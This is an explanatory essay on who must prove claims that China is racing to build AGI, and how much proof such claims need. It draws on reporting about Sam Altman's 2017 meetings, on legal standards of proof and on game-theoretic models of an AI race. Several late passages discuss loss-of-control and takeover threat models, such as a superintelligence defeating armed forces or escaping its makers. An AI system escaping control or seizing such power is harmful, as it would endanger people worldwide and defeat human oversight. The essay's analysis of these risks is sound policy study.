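# Claims about rival states' AI intentions: who must prove them, and how much risk they can justify

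## The argument that a rival will build it first, and what a burden of proof is

The rival argument is that we should accept the risk of building a dangerous technology because a worse rival will otherwise build it first. Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use this argument to defend the risks. For American companies and officials, the rival is usually China. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it.

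The argument depends on a claim about another state's plans. Most people who hear the claim cannot check it, but someone still has to decide what to do. Law and philosophy have long handled such situations by assigning a burden of proof, which is the duty to support a claim and to lose the point if the support falls short. The standard of proof is how strong that support must be.

### The 2017 meetings

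In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, in The New Yorker. Its main subject, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), was whether the people around Altman could trust him. A passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16* reports that in the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", which he said was already under way. OpenAI, he argued, would need billions in public money to keep up. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at later meetings. After one of them he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but according to Farrow and Marantz he never did.

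An official who looked into the matter concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, repeats this remark from the article and takes it to mean that Altman had made it all up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that officials found no evidence of such a project and allows that Altman may have either exaggerated or invented it. Kanchwala's reading seems safer, because people can make a sales pitch out of something they believe, and the official's remark is about how Altman used the claim.

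According to Zvi, Altman told the reporters that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. That disputes the wording, but not the meetings or the request for money. A few days after the article appeared, and after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he published a longer statement on his blog. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him on AI safety, his old board, Elon Musk and his "many other mistakes", but not on China.

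The story has weak points of its own. It was published almost nine years after the first meeting, and it does not name the officials. A court would be wary of it because of the rule against hearsay. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a witness generally may not repeat what an absent person said in order to prove that it is true. People rely on hearsay in everyday life, and readers of The New Yorker can reasonably give the account some weight. But "I've heard things" is especially weak hearsay, because it does not identify who said the things.

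Altman had made the same comparison earlier, before it involved China. In a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz recalls a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that AI needed a Manhattan Project. Marantz says the enemy in the comparison was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. Altman has continued to make milder forms of the argument in public. He warned a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he told senators that the future of AGI could be bright only with steps to secure "an American-led version of AI".

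### Five premises

Suppose Altman had sent his evidence, and it was good. The officials would have learned that China had a programme. They would still have lacked a reason to give OpenAI billions of dollars, because the rival argument needs more than that. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The rival is building the system, or means to.
2. The rival will get there first if we hold back.
3. That would be worse than the risk we add by going ahead.
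4. Our going faster would prevent it.
5. No safer course would do as well.

Holding back here means accepting slower development for the sake of safety, whether through added testing, a pause, or something in between. Racing is the opposite. It means developing AI with the main aim of moving faster than a rival, and giving up some safety to do so.

Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly divides the American case for racing into four claims that people usually treat as one. The claims are that an AI system could in principle give one superpower control over the rest, that it would be good for the United States to be that superpower, that the United States can build such a system soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to build it remains the best option for the United States even after other countries react. A person can accept any of these claims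 and reject the next, and the same is true of the five premises above.

The second premise is partly about how far behind the rival is. A six-month pause for testing would not let a rival three years behind win, however hard it is trying, but it might if the rival is only three months behind. Without knowing how far along China's programme is, nobody can use a report that it exists to judge how much time there is for safety work.

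The third premise compares two bad outcomes, so it depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be. People who fear it most have in mind what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. In Bostrom's wording, which Mateusz quotes, the advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That is a very high bar, and Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will in any of the three. A smaller lead for a rival could still greatly reduce a country's wealth, influence and security, but those losses have to be weighed against the danger of the technology itself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably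 the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If the worry is that such a system escapes its makers' control, it applies whoever the makers are. The third premise then needs a further claim, for instance that the rival would be more careless, or would do worse things with a system that stayed under control.

As for the fourth, speeding up may prompt the rival to speed up too. Mateusz notes that a country can gain power relative to its opponent in an arms race and still end up worse off than when it started.

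The fifth premise is the easiest to forget, and it was an open question inside OpenAI in 2017. Landymore retells how Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, suggested an international body for cooperation on AI safety to avoid a nuclear-style arms race. Greg Brockman, Altman's second-in-command, instead mused about getting powers such as China and Russia to bid against each other for the technology. Jack Clark, then the policy director, described the aim as a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others may do, and all of them end up worse off. Every nation would feel that it had to pay. The company dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting, and Brockman has since said that he was not serious. Hedley's suggestion might have failed too, but anyone who used the rival argument to ask the government for billions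 owed it some explanation of why an option like Hedley's would not work.

The probabilities of the five premises also multiply. Somebody who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think all five together are about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A defender of racing can reply that nobody needs certainty in order to act, and that one chance in three is enough when the stakes are so high. That may be right, but it replaces the flat claim that China is racing with a bet that it is, and judging the bet requires numerical estimates of the harm from racing and from not racing.

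### What "China intends" can mean

Even the first premise is several claims in one. "China intends" can end in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| China intends to... | What would support this | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| grow an AI industry | Subsidies, research budgets, plans to spread AI through factories and offices | Whether China wants to be ahead of anyone |
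| lead the world in AI | Official targets for rank or market share | Whether leading includes building AGI |
| build AGI | Money, chips and staff committed to general systems, with AGI as the stated or evident goal | What China would do with it, and how much risk it would run to be first |
| use AGI to dominate others | Plans for turning a lead in AI into control over other states | Whether the plans could work |

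An example of the second row comes from 2017, the year of Altman's first meeting, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a "New Generation AI Development Plan". CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes the plan as aiming to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. The plan openly declared an intention to lead, which a listener could easily turn into a secret crash programme to build AGI after two or three retellings. Whether this happened in Altman's case is a guess, but the two claims are clearly different. Mateusz makes a parallel point about the last row, that Chinese talk of leading in AI and using it to strengthen the country economically, politically and militarily is not the same as seeking complete world domination.

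The slide works in the other direction too. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first and that American talk of a race is misleading. If that is right, it is strong evidence against the claim in the third row, at least for now, but weak evidence against the one in the second, and Beijing could still change its mind. "China" can also mean different actors. The ambition of one company's founder is poor evidence of what the Communist Party's leadership has decided, just as Altman's plans were not American policy in 2017.

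### Who has to persuade whom

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) takes up an example from outside the courtroom that John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, used to explain the burden of proof. A owns some property and wants M to invest in it, but B is against the idea. M will invest only if he can learn that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, he keeps his money, and B wins without proving anything. Wigmore called A's position the "risk of nonpersuasion", and for him that risk was the burden of proof. The meetings of 2017 resemble this example, with Altman in the place of A and the officials in the place of M.

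Wigmore added that doing nothing is not entirely safe for B, because B cannot know how strong an argument M will need, and a weak one might be enough.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to have convinced the judge or jury by the end of the trial, and it stays with one side throughout. The burden of production is the duty to offer evidence on a particular point, and it can pass from one side to the other during the trial. A party that offers no evidence may lose the point before the jury considers it. Lawyers also speak of a tactical burden, which is a sensible party's judgement that it is currently losing and should respond, though no rule requires it to.

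Walton and Macagno continue Wigmore's example to show how the duty to produce evidence moves. A says that an expert town planner expects property values in the area to rise. B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits it, and adds that many other experts agree. Each step shifts the duty to the other party, but A must persuade M throughout. Had Altman named a source in 2017, the duty would have shifted to the officials, who could have questioned whether the source was in a position to know or had a motive to exaggerate. He named none, so the duty to produce evidence stayed with him.

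Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have called it a "hasty transference" to carry legal concepts such as the burden of proof into everyday argument, which has no agreed rules. Walton and Macagno defend the transfer, but their own account shows why it is difficult. Fixing a burden for a whole discussion requires settling at the outset who the parties are, what thesis someone must prove or cast doubt on, and what standard applies. A public quarrel over AI policy begins with none of these settled, as they would be in a court before the first witness speaks. Walton and Macagno say that people deliberating about what to do start without any burden, and that one arises only when somebody makes a proposal, because the others may then fairly expect that person to defend it.

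The two sides of the AI debate disagree about who is making the proposal and therefore has to prove their case. People who see dangerous development as a departure from ordinary prudence think the proposer is the company that wants to go ahead, and that it must show that the rival is real. People who see technical progress as the normal course of things think the proposer is whoever wants to slow it down, and that this person must show that slowing down is safe given competition from China. Arguments over the burden of proof in this field are often about which of these is the right starting point, though people rarely put it that way. Such a starting point is called a presumption, something taken as true until someone shows otherwise. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) treats it as a status that attaches to a claim and moves the burden onto whoever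 denies it. Under the presumption of innocence, for example, the prosecution must prove guilt and the accused need not prove anything.

Doubting a claim also requires less than denying it. In a dissent, as Walton and Macagno call it, only one side has a thesis, and the other only has to show that the attempt to prove it fails. In a dispute, both sides have a thesis to prove. An official who tells Altman "you have not shown me that China is doing this" is in a dissent and needs no evidence about China, but a writer who states that China is not racing to AGI is in a dispute and must provide some.

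### How strong the proof must be

American law has three main standards of proof, and writers often attach rough probabilities to them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant wins on a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely than not, a probability above 0.5. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts have declined to put a number on that, but scholars tend to assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion. Certain special cases use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence". There are also weaker standards, such as probable cause, which is enough to justify a search. The distinction is useful outside the courts too, since a tip may be strong enough to justify an investigation by analysts but too weak to justify releasing billions of dollars.

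Why should one standard be higher than another? The usual answer is that mistakes differ in cost. The law article *Burden of Proof* describes a strict standard as a way of dividing error between mistakes of commission, in which a court holds someone liable wrongly, and mistakes of omission, in which it wrongly lets someone off. John Kaplan gave the idea a formula in 1968. Let *P* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *D*<sub>ag</sub> the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*<sub>ci</sub> the harm of convicting an innocent one. The court should convict when the expected harm of acquitting is the greater:

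*P* × *D*<sub>ag</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *D*<sub>ci</sub>

A little rearranging gives the lowest probability at which conviction makes sense:

*P* > 1 / (1 + *D*<sub>ag</sub> / *D*<sub>ci</sub>)

If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the civil standard. If convicting the innocent person is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. If acquitting the guilty person is worse, the threshold falls below 0.5, so the formula doesn't always favor caution about accusations. People who accept the same formula can therefore reach opposite conclusions about China because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

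Even a high probability may not meet a burden of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners attack and kill a guard while one refuses to join in. The authorities pick a prisoner at random and charge him. With no other evidence, the probability of his guilt is 0.96, above the notional threshold of 0.95, yet most people agree that the court must acquit him. One common explanation is that none of the evidence is about this man in particular. Philosophers disagree about how widely this point applies, but it bears on a familiar argument in the AI debate, that great powers always pursue powerful weapons, so China must be pursuing this one. Even if the generalisation were sound, it would be evidence about great powers, and it would be the same whether or not Beijing had started a programme. Someone could still use it to place a bet, but anyone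 who says "China has launched a programme" is claiming to know more than the generalisation can show.

### When silence counts as evidence

A defender of the rival argument who is asked for proof can always reply, "You cannot show that they are not racing". Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance. The legal scholar Richard Gaskins summed up its form as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Walton observes that many traditional fallacies, including this one, persuade because they shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing in the heat of a dispute. A sceptic can commit the same fallacy just as easily by arguing, "No one has found a Chinese AGI programme, so there isn't one".

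Some arguments from silence are good. Ronald Allen, replying to Gaskins, pointed out that a court must decide under uncertainty, so a rule for what to do when the evidence runs out is legitimate as long as everyone knows it beforehand. Silence can also be informative when we would probably have seen evidence if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio, a standard measure of this, compares how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Richard Lempert, the blood at a crime scene is type A, as is the blood of the accused and of half the suspect population. The match is certain if he is guilty and has a probability of 0.5 if he is innocent, a ratio of two to one.

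The same calculation applies when analysts find nothing. Suppose they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Chinese project of the size Altman described, if it existed. They would then have a 20 per cent chance of finding nothing if the project existed and, ignoring false alarms, a 100 per cent chance if it did not. Someone who initially put the probability that the project existed at 50 per cent should lower it to about 17 per cent (0.2 divided by 1.2). If the chance of detection were only 10 per cent, finding nothing should lower it only to about 47 per cent.

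The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how well the official who looked into Altman's claim searched. Neither Landymore nor Kanchwala describes the search. The size of the alleged project matters too. A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project needs many people and a lot of money, so it is harder to hide than a small team in one laboratory. Failing to find it is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't exist, although the Manhattan Project itself was secret. A claimant who retreats to a smaller or vaguer project makes the claim harder to refute, but also gives the listener less reason to spend billions in response.

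Each side can complain that the other demands impossible proof. Nobody can search every building in China to certify that no secret programme exists, and a company in San Francisco has no ready way to prove what Chinese leaders privately intend. Lawyers call a duty to prove what cannot be proved *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof. Legal systems deal with it by moving the burden to the other party or by giving the party that carries it extra rights, but neither remedy settles who should carry the burden over China's AI plans.

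There are three main views on who must prove a claim about a rival's intentions. The first is that whoever cites a rival to justify a risk must prove the claim before using it as a justification. The second, the worst-case rule, is that one should act as if a rival has the most dangerous intentions it could have unless there is good evidence that it does not. The third is that neither side has a fixed burden of proof, and the decision should depend on how likely it is that the rival is racing and how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction.

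## The view that whoever cites a rival to justify a risk must prove the claim

Under this view, the strictest of the three, a company that wants to skip six months of safety tests because China is close behind would first have to produce its evidence about China. If the evidence falls short, the claim gets no weight in the decision, even if nobody believes it is false, and the company has to defend skipping the tests on other grounds.

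The case for this view rests on a rule of ordinary argument, a point about risk, and how lawyers and philosophers have treated wars that one state starts because of what it believes another is planning.

### The duty to support what one asserts

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the remark alongside Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

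Hegseth compared two dangers and said which is bigger. A listener can reasonably ask how he knows, and in ordinary argument he has to answer, because he made the comparison and wants people to act on it. Requiring listeners to refute every allegation would be unworkable. Whoever made the most allegations would win, because alleging a secret programme in another country takes a minute and looking for one takes months.

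The main objection is that people who want to hold back also make claims about the rival, and should have to prove them too. They say or assume that China is years behind, or that it would slow down if America did.

On this view, a critic who only doubts a developer's claim about a rival does not need to provide evidence. But a critic who tells a Senate committee that a six-month pause is safe, because Chinese companies could not catch up in that time, has made a claim about China and must support it with evidence.

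Defenders of racing can fairly reply that the investor in Wigmore's example is no worse off if he stays in doubt and keeps his money, but a government in doubt about China still has to choose how fast to develop AI. If it goes slowly, it is acting as though the danger from China were small, whatever its officials believe. The rule that people should support what they assert requires each side to support its own claims, but it doesn't tell the government what to do when both sides fail to do so. Defenders of the strict view therefore need a reason to treat the two failures differently, and they find it in the kind of risk that racing creates.

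### Risks to people who have not agreed to them

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. Without exceptions, this right would rule out driving, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he therefore allows exposing a person to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian, for example, puts up with the danger from traffic, and in return she gets ambulances, stocked shops and the chance to drive.

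Suppose a company's work on AI might cause a disaster that kills people everywhere. A farmer in Brazil never agreed to that risk. The company may tell her that she is better off because otherwise China would build the same thing with less care. If this is true, she gets some protection in return for the risk, but if there is no Chinese project, she gets only the ordinary benefits of AI somewhat sooner. The claim about China is therefore part of the justification the company owes her, and she has no reason to accept it unless someone has checked it.

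Robert Nozick considered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people may impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Compensation is not an alternative when the risk is death, because nobody can compensate the dead, and a disaster may also kill whoever owes the payment.

A defender of racing can answer that holding back also exposes the farmer to a risk she never agreed to, the risk of a Chinese system. That is true, but the danger then comes from China, not from the company that held back. Whether this difference matters depends on whether doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which is an old dispute. Most people's moral habits suggest that it is worse, and the strict view relies on this. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count will see no reason to put the burden of proof on one side, and will want to weigh the probabilities and stakes of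 both racing and holding back.

Environmental law has a rule for similar cases, the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This form does not specify who must prove what. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists set out the strong form in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. Under the strong form, an AI developer would have to show that its system was safe enough before building it, and could not cite a rival's plans instead.

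The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks and the principle therefore forbids them all. His objection applies to AI. Chinese domination and losing control of a machine would both be "serious or irreversible", so a defender of racing can invoke the principle too and call racing the precaution.

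A partial reply is that a precaution usually means something that lowers one danger without adding much to another, such as guarding a company's models against theft. Building the dangerous system sooner is an unusual precaution because it adds to the kind of danger it is meant to reduce. It might still be the only precaution left in some situations, but then it matters a great deal whether the situation is real.

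### Preventive war as a precedent

Governments have long faced a similar problem when deciding whether to go to war over what they think a neighbour is planning. Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive war, which responds to an attack that is about to happen, from preventive war, which responds to a danger that may take years to grow. An argument that cites a rival's AI plans to justify a risk is closer to the case for preventive war, since it usually concerns a system the rival has not yet built.

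The classic test for a claim of self-defence comes from a raid in 1837. British militia from Upper Canada crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a small steamer that Canadian rebels were using, and set it adrift above the falls. Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada called this a necessary measure of self-defence, and that the American secretary of state, John Forsyth, replied that the facts available to him ruled that out. In April 1841 Forsyth's successor, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British envoy that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

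Webster settled both who had to prove the claim and how much they had to prove. It is doubtful that Britain could have met this burden. *The Merits of the Case* cites one historian who concluded that the raid "hardly met the requirements", though in 1842 the English lawyer Robert Phillimore defended it, arguing that rebels with American artillery had been firing on the frontier day and night. A race to superintelligence would fail Webster's test because it leaves years for deliberation.

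Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves every state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs. States must report any action they take in self-defense to the Security Council. Read literally, the article does not permit preventive war, although some governments and lawyers hold that an older, wider right of self-defense still exists alongside it.

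Nicaragua brought the first major test of Article 51 before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports. It said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaraguan aggression. The judges rejected this defence by twelve votes to three, according to the Court's press summary of *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

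Both governments had acted partly in secret, and the United States had withdrawn from the case, so the judges had to explain what they would accept as evidence. Their rules, set out in the full judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, are easy to apply to claims about Chinese AI. The judges used press reports to support other evidence but not to prove a fact, because many reports may come from one source and then count for no more than that source. They gave little weight to hearsay and did not accept a witness's opinion that something had probably happened as proof. They most readily believed officials who admitted something that hurt their own side.

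By these rules, ten articles that all rely on one unnamed briefing provide very little evidence. An American AI executive who says that China is close behind is speaking in his own interest. He would be more credible if he said that China was far behind, because that would weaken his case for public money and light regulation.

The judges also separated what had happened from who was responsible. According to Akarinohon's *Nicaragua v. United States*, a reference entry on the case, they found that arms had flowed from Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador between 1979 and 1981, but they did not find enough evidence that the Nicaraguan government was responsible. Similarly, evidence of a Chinese laboratory's ambitions is not enough to establish what Beijing itself plans.

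Much stronger evidence proved insufficient in a later case. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six crew members. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, claiming self-defence. Iran eventually sued. In *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice required the United States to show that Iran was responsible for an armed attack on it, that the US response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were a legitimate military target.

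The American lawyers presented satellite pictures of what they said were Iranian missile sites, an expert's report on fragments from similar attacks, and the statement of a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead. They also cited a threat Iran's president had made three months earlier to attack the United States if it did not leave the region. The International Court of Justice (2003) was not persuaded. The judges found the pictures unclear. The officer had given his statement ten years after the event, and the Arabic version, which he had also signed, did not mention the missile's direction. The judges also found that the threat could not establish that Iran had carried out a later attack.

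The United States had attacked more platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged one of its warships. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and the United States lost that point too.

Iran had a theory of its own, that Iraq had fired the missile. The judges said that they did not have to decide between the two countries. The United States had used force, so it had the burden, and if the evidence could not establish that Iran fired the missile, then the United States had not met it. This is the best legal answer to the objection that both sides in the AI debate make claims about the rival. Iran made a claim and did not have to prove it, because it was not using the claim to justify an attack. (Iran did not win the case, however. The Court dismissed its suit on a separate point about trade.)

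The United States also asked for some discretion to judge in good faith what its security required. The judges refused, calling the test of necessity "strict and objective". They added that the United States had complained to Iran many times about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that it had not thought attacking the platforms was necessary. Similarly, if an AI company says that China is about to overtake it but takes few precautions against Chinese theft of its models, that is some evidence that the company doesn't believe its own claim.

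The Court's standard of proof is not entirely clear. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in its decisions, while a thesis by Bills says the Court asks for "conclusive" evidence of grave allegations and "sufficient" evidence in other types of case. The oil platforms case also concerned a missile that had already hit a ship. A plan for the future leaves no fragments or serial numbers, so the kind of proof the judges wanted may be impossible to get before it is too late.

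After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, several philosophers asked what standard claims about the future should meet. In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban argues that if every state had a general right to strike first at a growing threat, rivalries would become more dangerous, because each side's preparations would give the other a ground for attack. He would allow preventive war only against a rogue state, which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do harm. Outsiders can observe most of these without knowing what the state's leaders privately intend.

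In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane focus more on who checks the claim. A government that wanted to strike would first put its case to the Security Council, and afterwards an impartial commission would investigate whether its claims were true. The government would face penalties if the claims were false, and states that had opposed the strike would have to help with the costs if the claims were true. This scheme is fairer to the defender of racing than the rule in the oil platforms case, because those who deny a threat also face consequences for being wrong.

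In a 2006 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Randall Dipert argues that just war theory has neglected how much a government must know before it acts. He doesn't rule out preventive war, but he thinks the threshold of certainty should be high. None of these philosophers demands complete proof, but they would be very unlikely to accept what Altman told the officials in 2017.

### How far racing resembles an attack

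A company that races to train a large model may never hurt anyone, whereas a navy that shells an oil platform does certain and deliberate damage. That is a good reason to require less proof to justify racing than a court would require to excuse a bombardment.

The legal starting points also differ. The UN Charter bans the use of force, so a state that pleads self-defence is asking for an exception. No comparable rule forbids building advanced AI, so a developer can fairly say that it needs no exception. Defenders of the strict view have to answer that the ban on force exists to protect people from grave harm, and that the same reason applies to a technology that its own makers have called a possible threat to humanity's existence. This argument is persuasive for the few systems that might be that dangerous, but much less so for the rest of AI.

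In one respect, racing is harder to justify than a preventive strike. Buchanan and Keohane defend preventive force partly on the ground that its target may have wronged others by putting them in extreme danger. But a race endangers most of the world's population, who have threatened nobody.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example that illustrates the difference, though the paper uses it for another purpose. In the example, American leaders believe that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will lose control of it and humanity will die out. If they do not build it, they believe there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. They regard a Chinese success as no better than extinction, so in their view building it halves the chance of the worst outcome.

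The Brazilian farmer may disagree, since she would mind dying much more than she would mind a Chinese victory. If America builds the system, her chance of dying from it is 10 per cent. If America holds back, it is 20 per cent multiplied by the chance that China would lose control. The American project makes her safer only if that chance is over 50 per cent. So even if the leaders are entirely right about China's plans, they still owe her evidence that China would be more than five times as likely as America to lose control.

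### Why a real rival would not be enough

This points to a stronger form of the view. Anyone who relies on the rival argument would have to prove that the rival is building the system and also support the argument's other premises, above all that going faster would prevent the harm and that no safer course would work as well.

The writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. If America got AGI a year or two before China, China's leaders would see that it is possible and begin a crash programme. America could then sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and the mild ones would not keep China from getting AGI. Someone who wants others to accept a serious risk to gain a lead should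 be able to say what they would do with it.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last even that long. Unlike the space race, which ended when someone reached the Moon, competition in AI has no finish line. Knowledge also leaks from the leader to everyone else, so a leader that speeds up can speed up its rivals too. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the general approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

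Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where an advantage rests on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They also admit that an AI system able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one. They doubt this would happen, because research usually brings diminishing returns and the system would still need hardware and electricity. This is the weakest part of their case, because a defender of racing needs only a fair chance that their forecast is wrong.

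Katzke and Futerman address the case that Arbel and Tokson find unlikely. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would arrive through a very rapid leap and give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned mainly with survival. These assumptions make a Chinese superintelligence frightening, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make the race itself extremely dangerous.

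If Chinese leaders understood that an American system would soon leave them defenceless, they would have strong reasons to stop it first, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid that danger. China might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to race either. America might hide its project, though they think a project so large is unlikely to stay hidden. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and America would have no time to spare for safety.

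Control would be a problem even without a war. A machine that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, and its makers would have little time to learn how to control it because it would have gained this ability so quickly. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country's voters, courts and legislature as over the Chinese government, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

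Together, the two works make the rival argument hard to defend. If AI improves gradually, a lead fades and winning is worth less than it seems, while a sudden leap would make winning very valuable but may make the race deadly. A defender of racing could argue for a middle case, in which AI improves slowly enough to control but a lead still lasts long enough to matter. That may be possible, but it is a much more specific claim than "China will build it first" and needs its own evidence.

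Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma. In this situation, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with made-up scores. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

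10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/9.

With these scores, America should race only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that China is racing, which is close to the criminal standard of proof.

The result depends heavily on the score of zero for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman say that states treat complete helplessness before a rival as a worst case, but they score it only one point worse than a race. If the score for holding back alone were −20, America should race once it was about 28 per cent sure that China was racing. They could reply that a race is nearly as bad as helplessness because it may well end in war or loss of control. Much of the disagreement about the standard of proof is over whether a race is that bad.

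Some supporters of racing agree that cooperation would be best but think it is hopeless, so they see winning as the next best option. Katzke and Futerman answer that rational states would want to cooperate once they saw how dangerous the race was, and that verification would not have to be perfect. But if the two governments do not see the danger, or cannot check on each other well enough, much of the case for winning remains.

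### The excuse that someone else will do it

A company might accept all this and still say that refusing would be pointless, because someone else would build the system anyway. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines this excuse. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks his country should not do such research, but knows that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover, a philosopher, remarks that a hired killer could usually make the same excuse.

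Glover is a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, so he cannot simply reply that some acts are always wrong. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, explains that in his view an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he argues that acts that seem to make no difference usually do make one. The scientist could have spent his time on something useful. By taking the job, he makes the work more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement, and he can no longer protest against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

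Glover has a separate answer for people who say that their own share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all the plates are empty. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. An AI company that adds a little pressure to a race among many companies is in much the same position.

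Glover concedes that the excuse sometimes holds. If the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other job prospects, taking the job may be the right choice. He contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could matter enormously. A leading AI company is more like Russell, because governments listen to it, investors and engineers follow it, and its releases show competitors what is possible.

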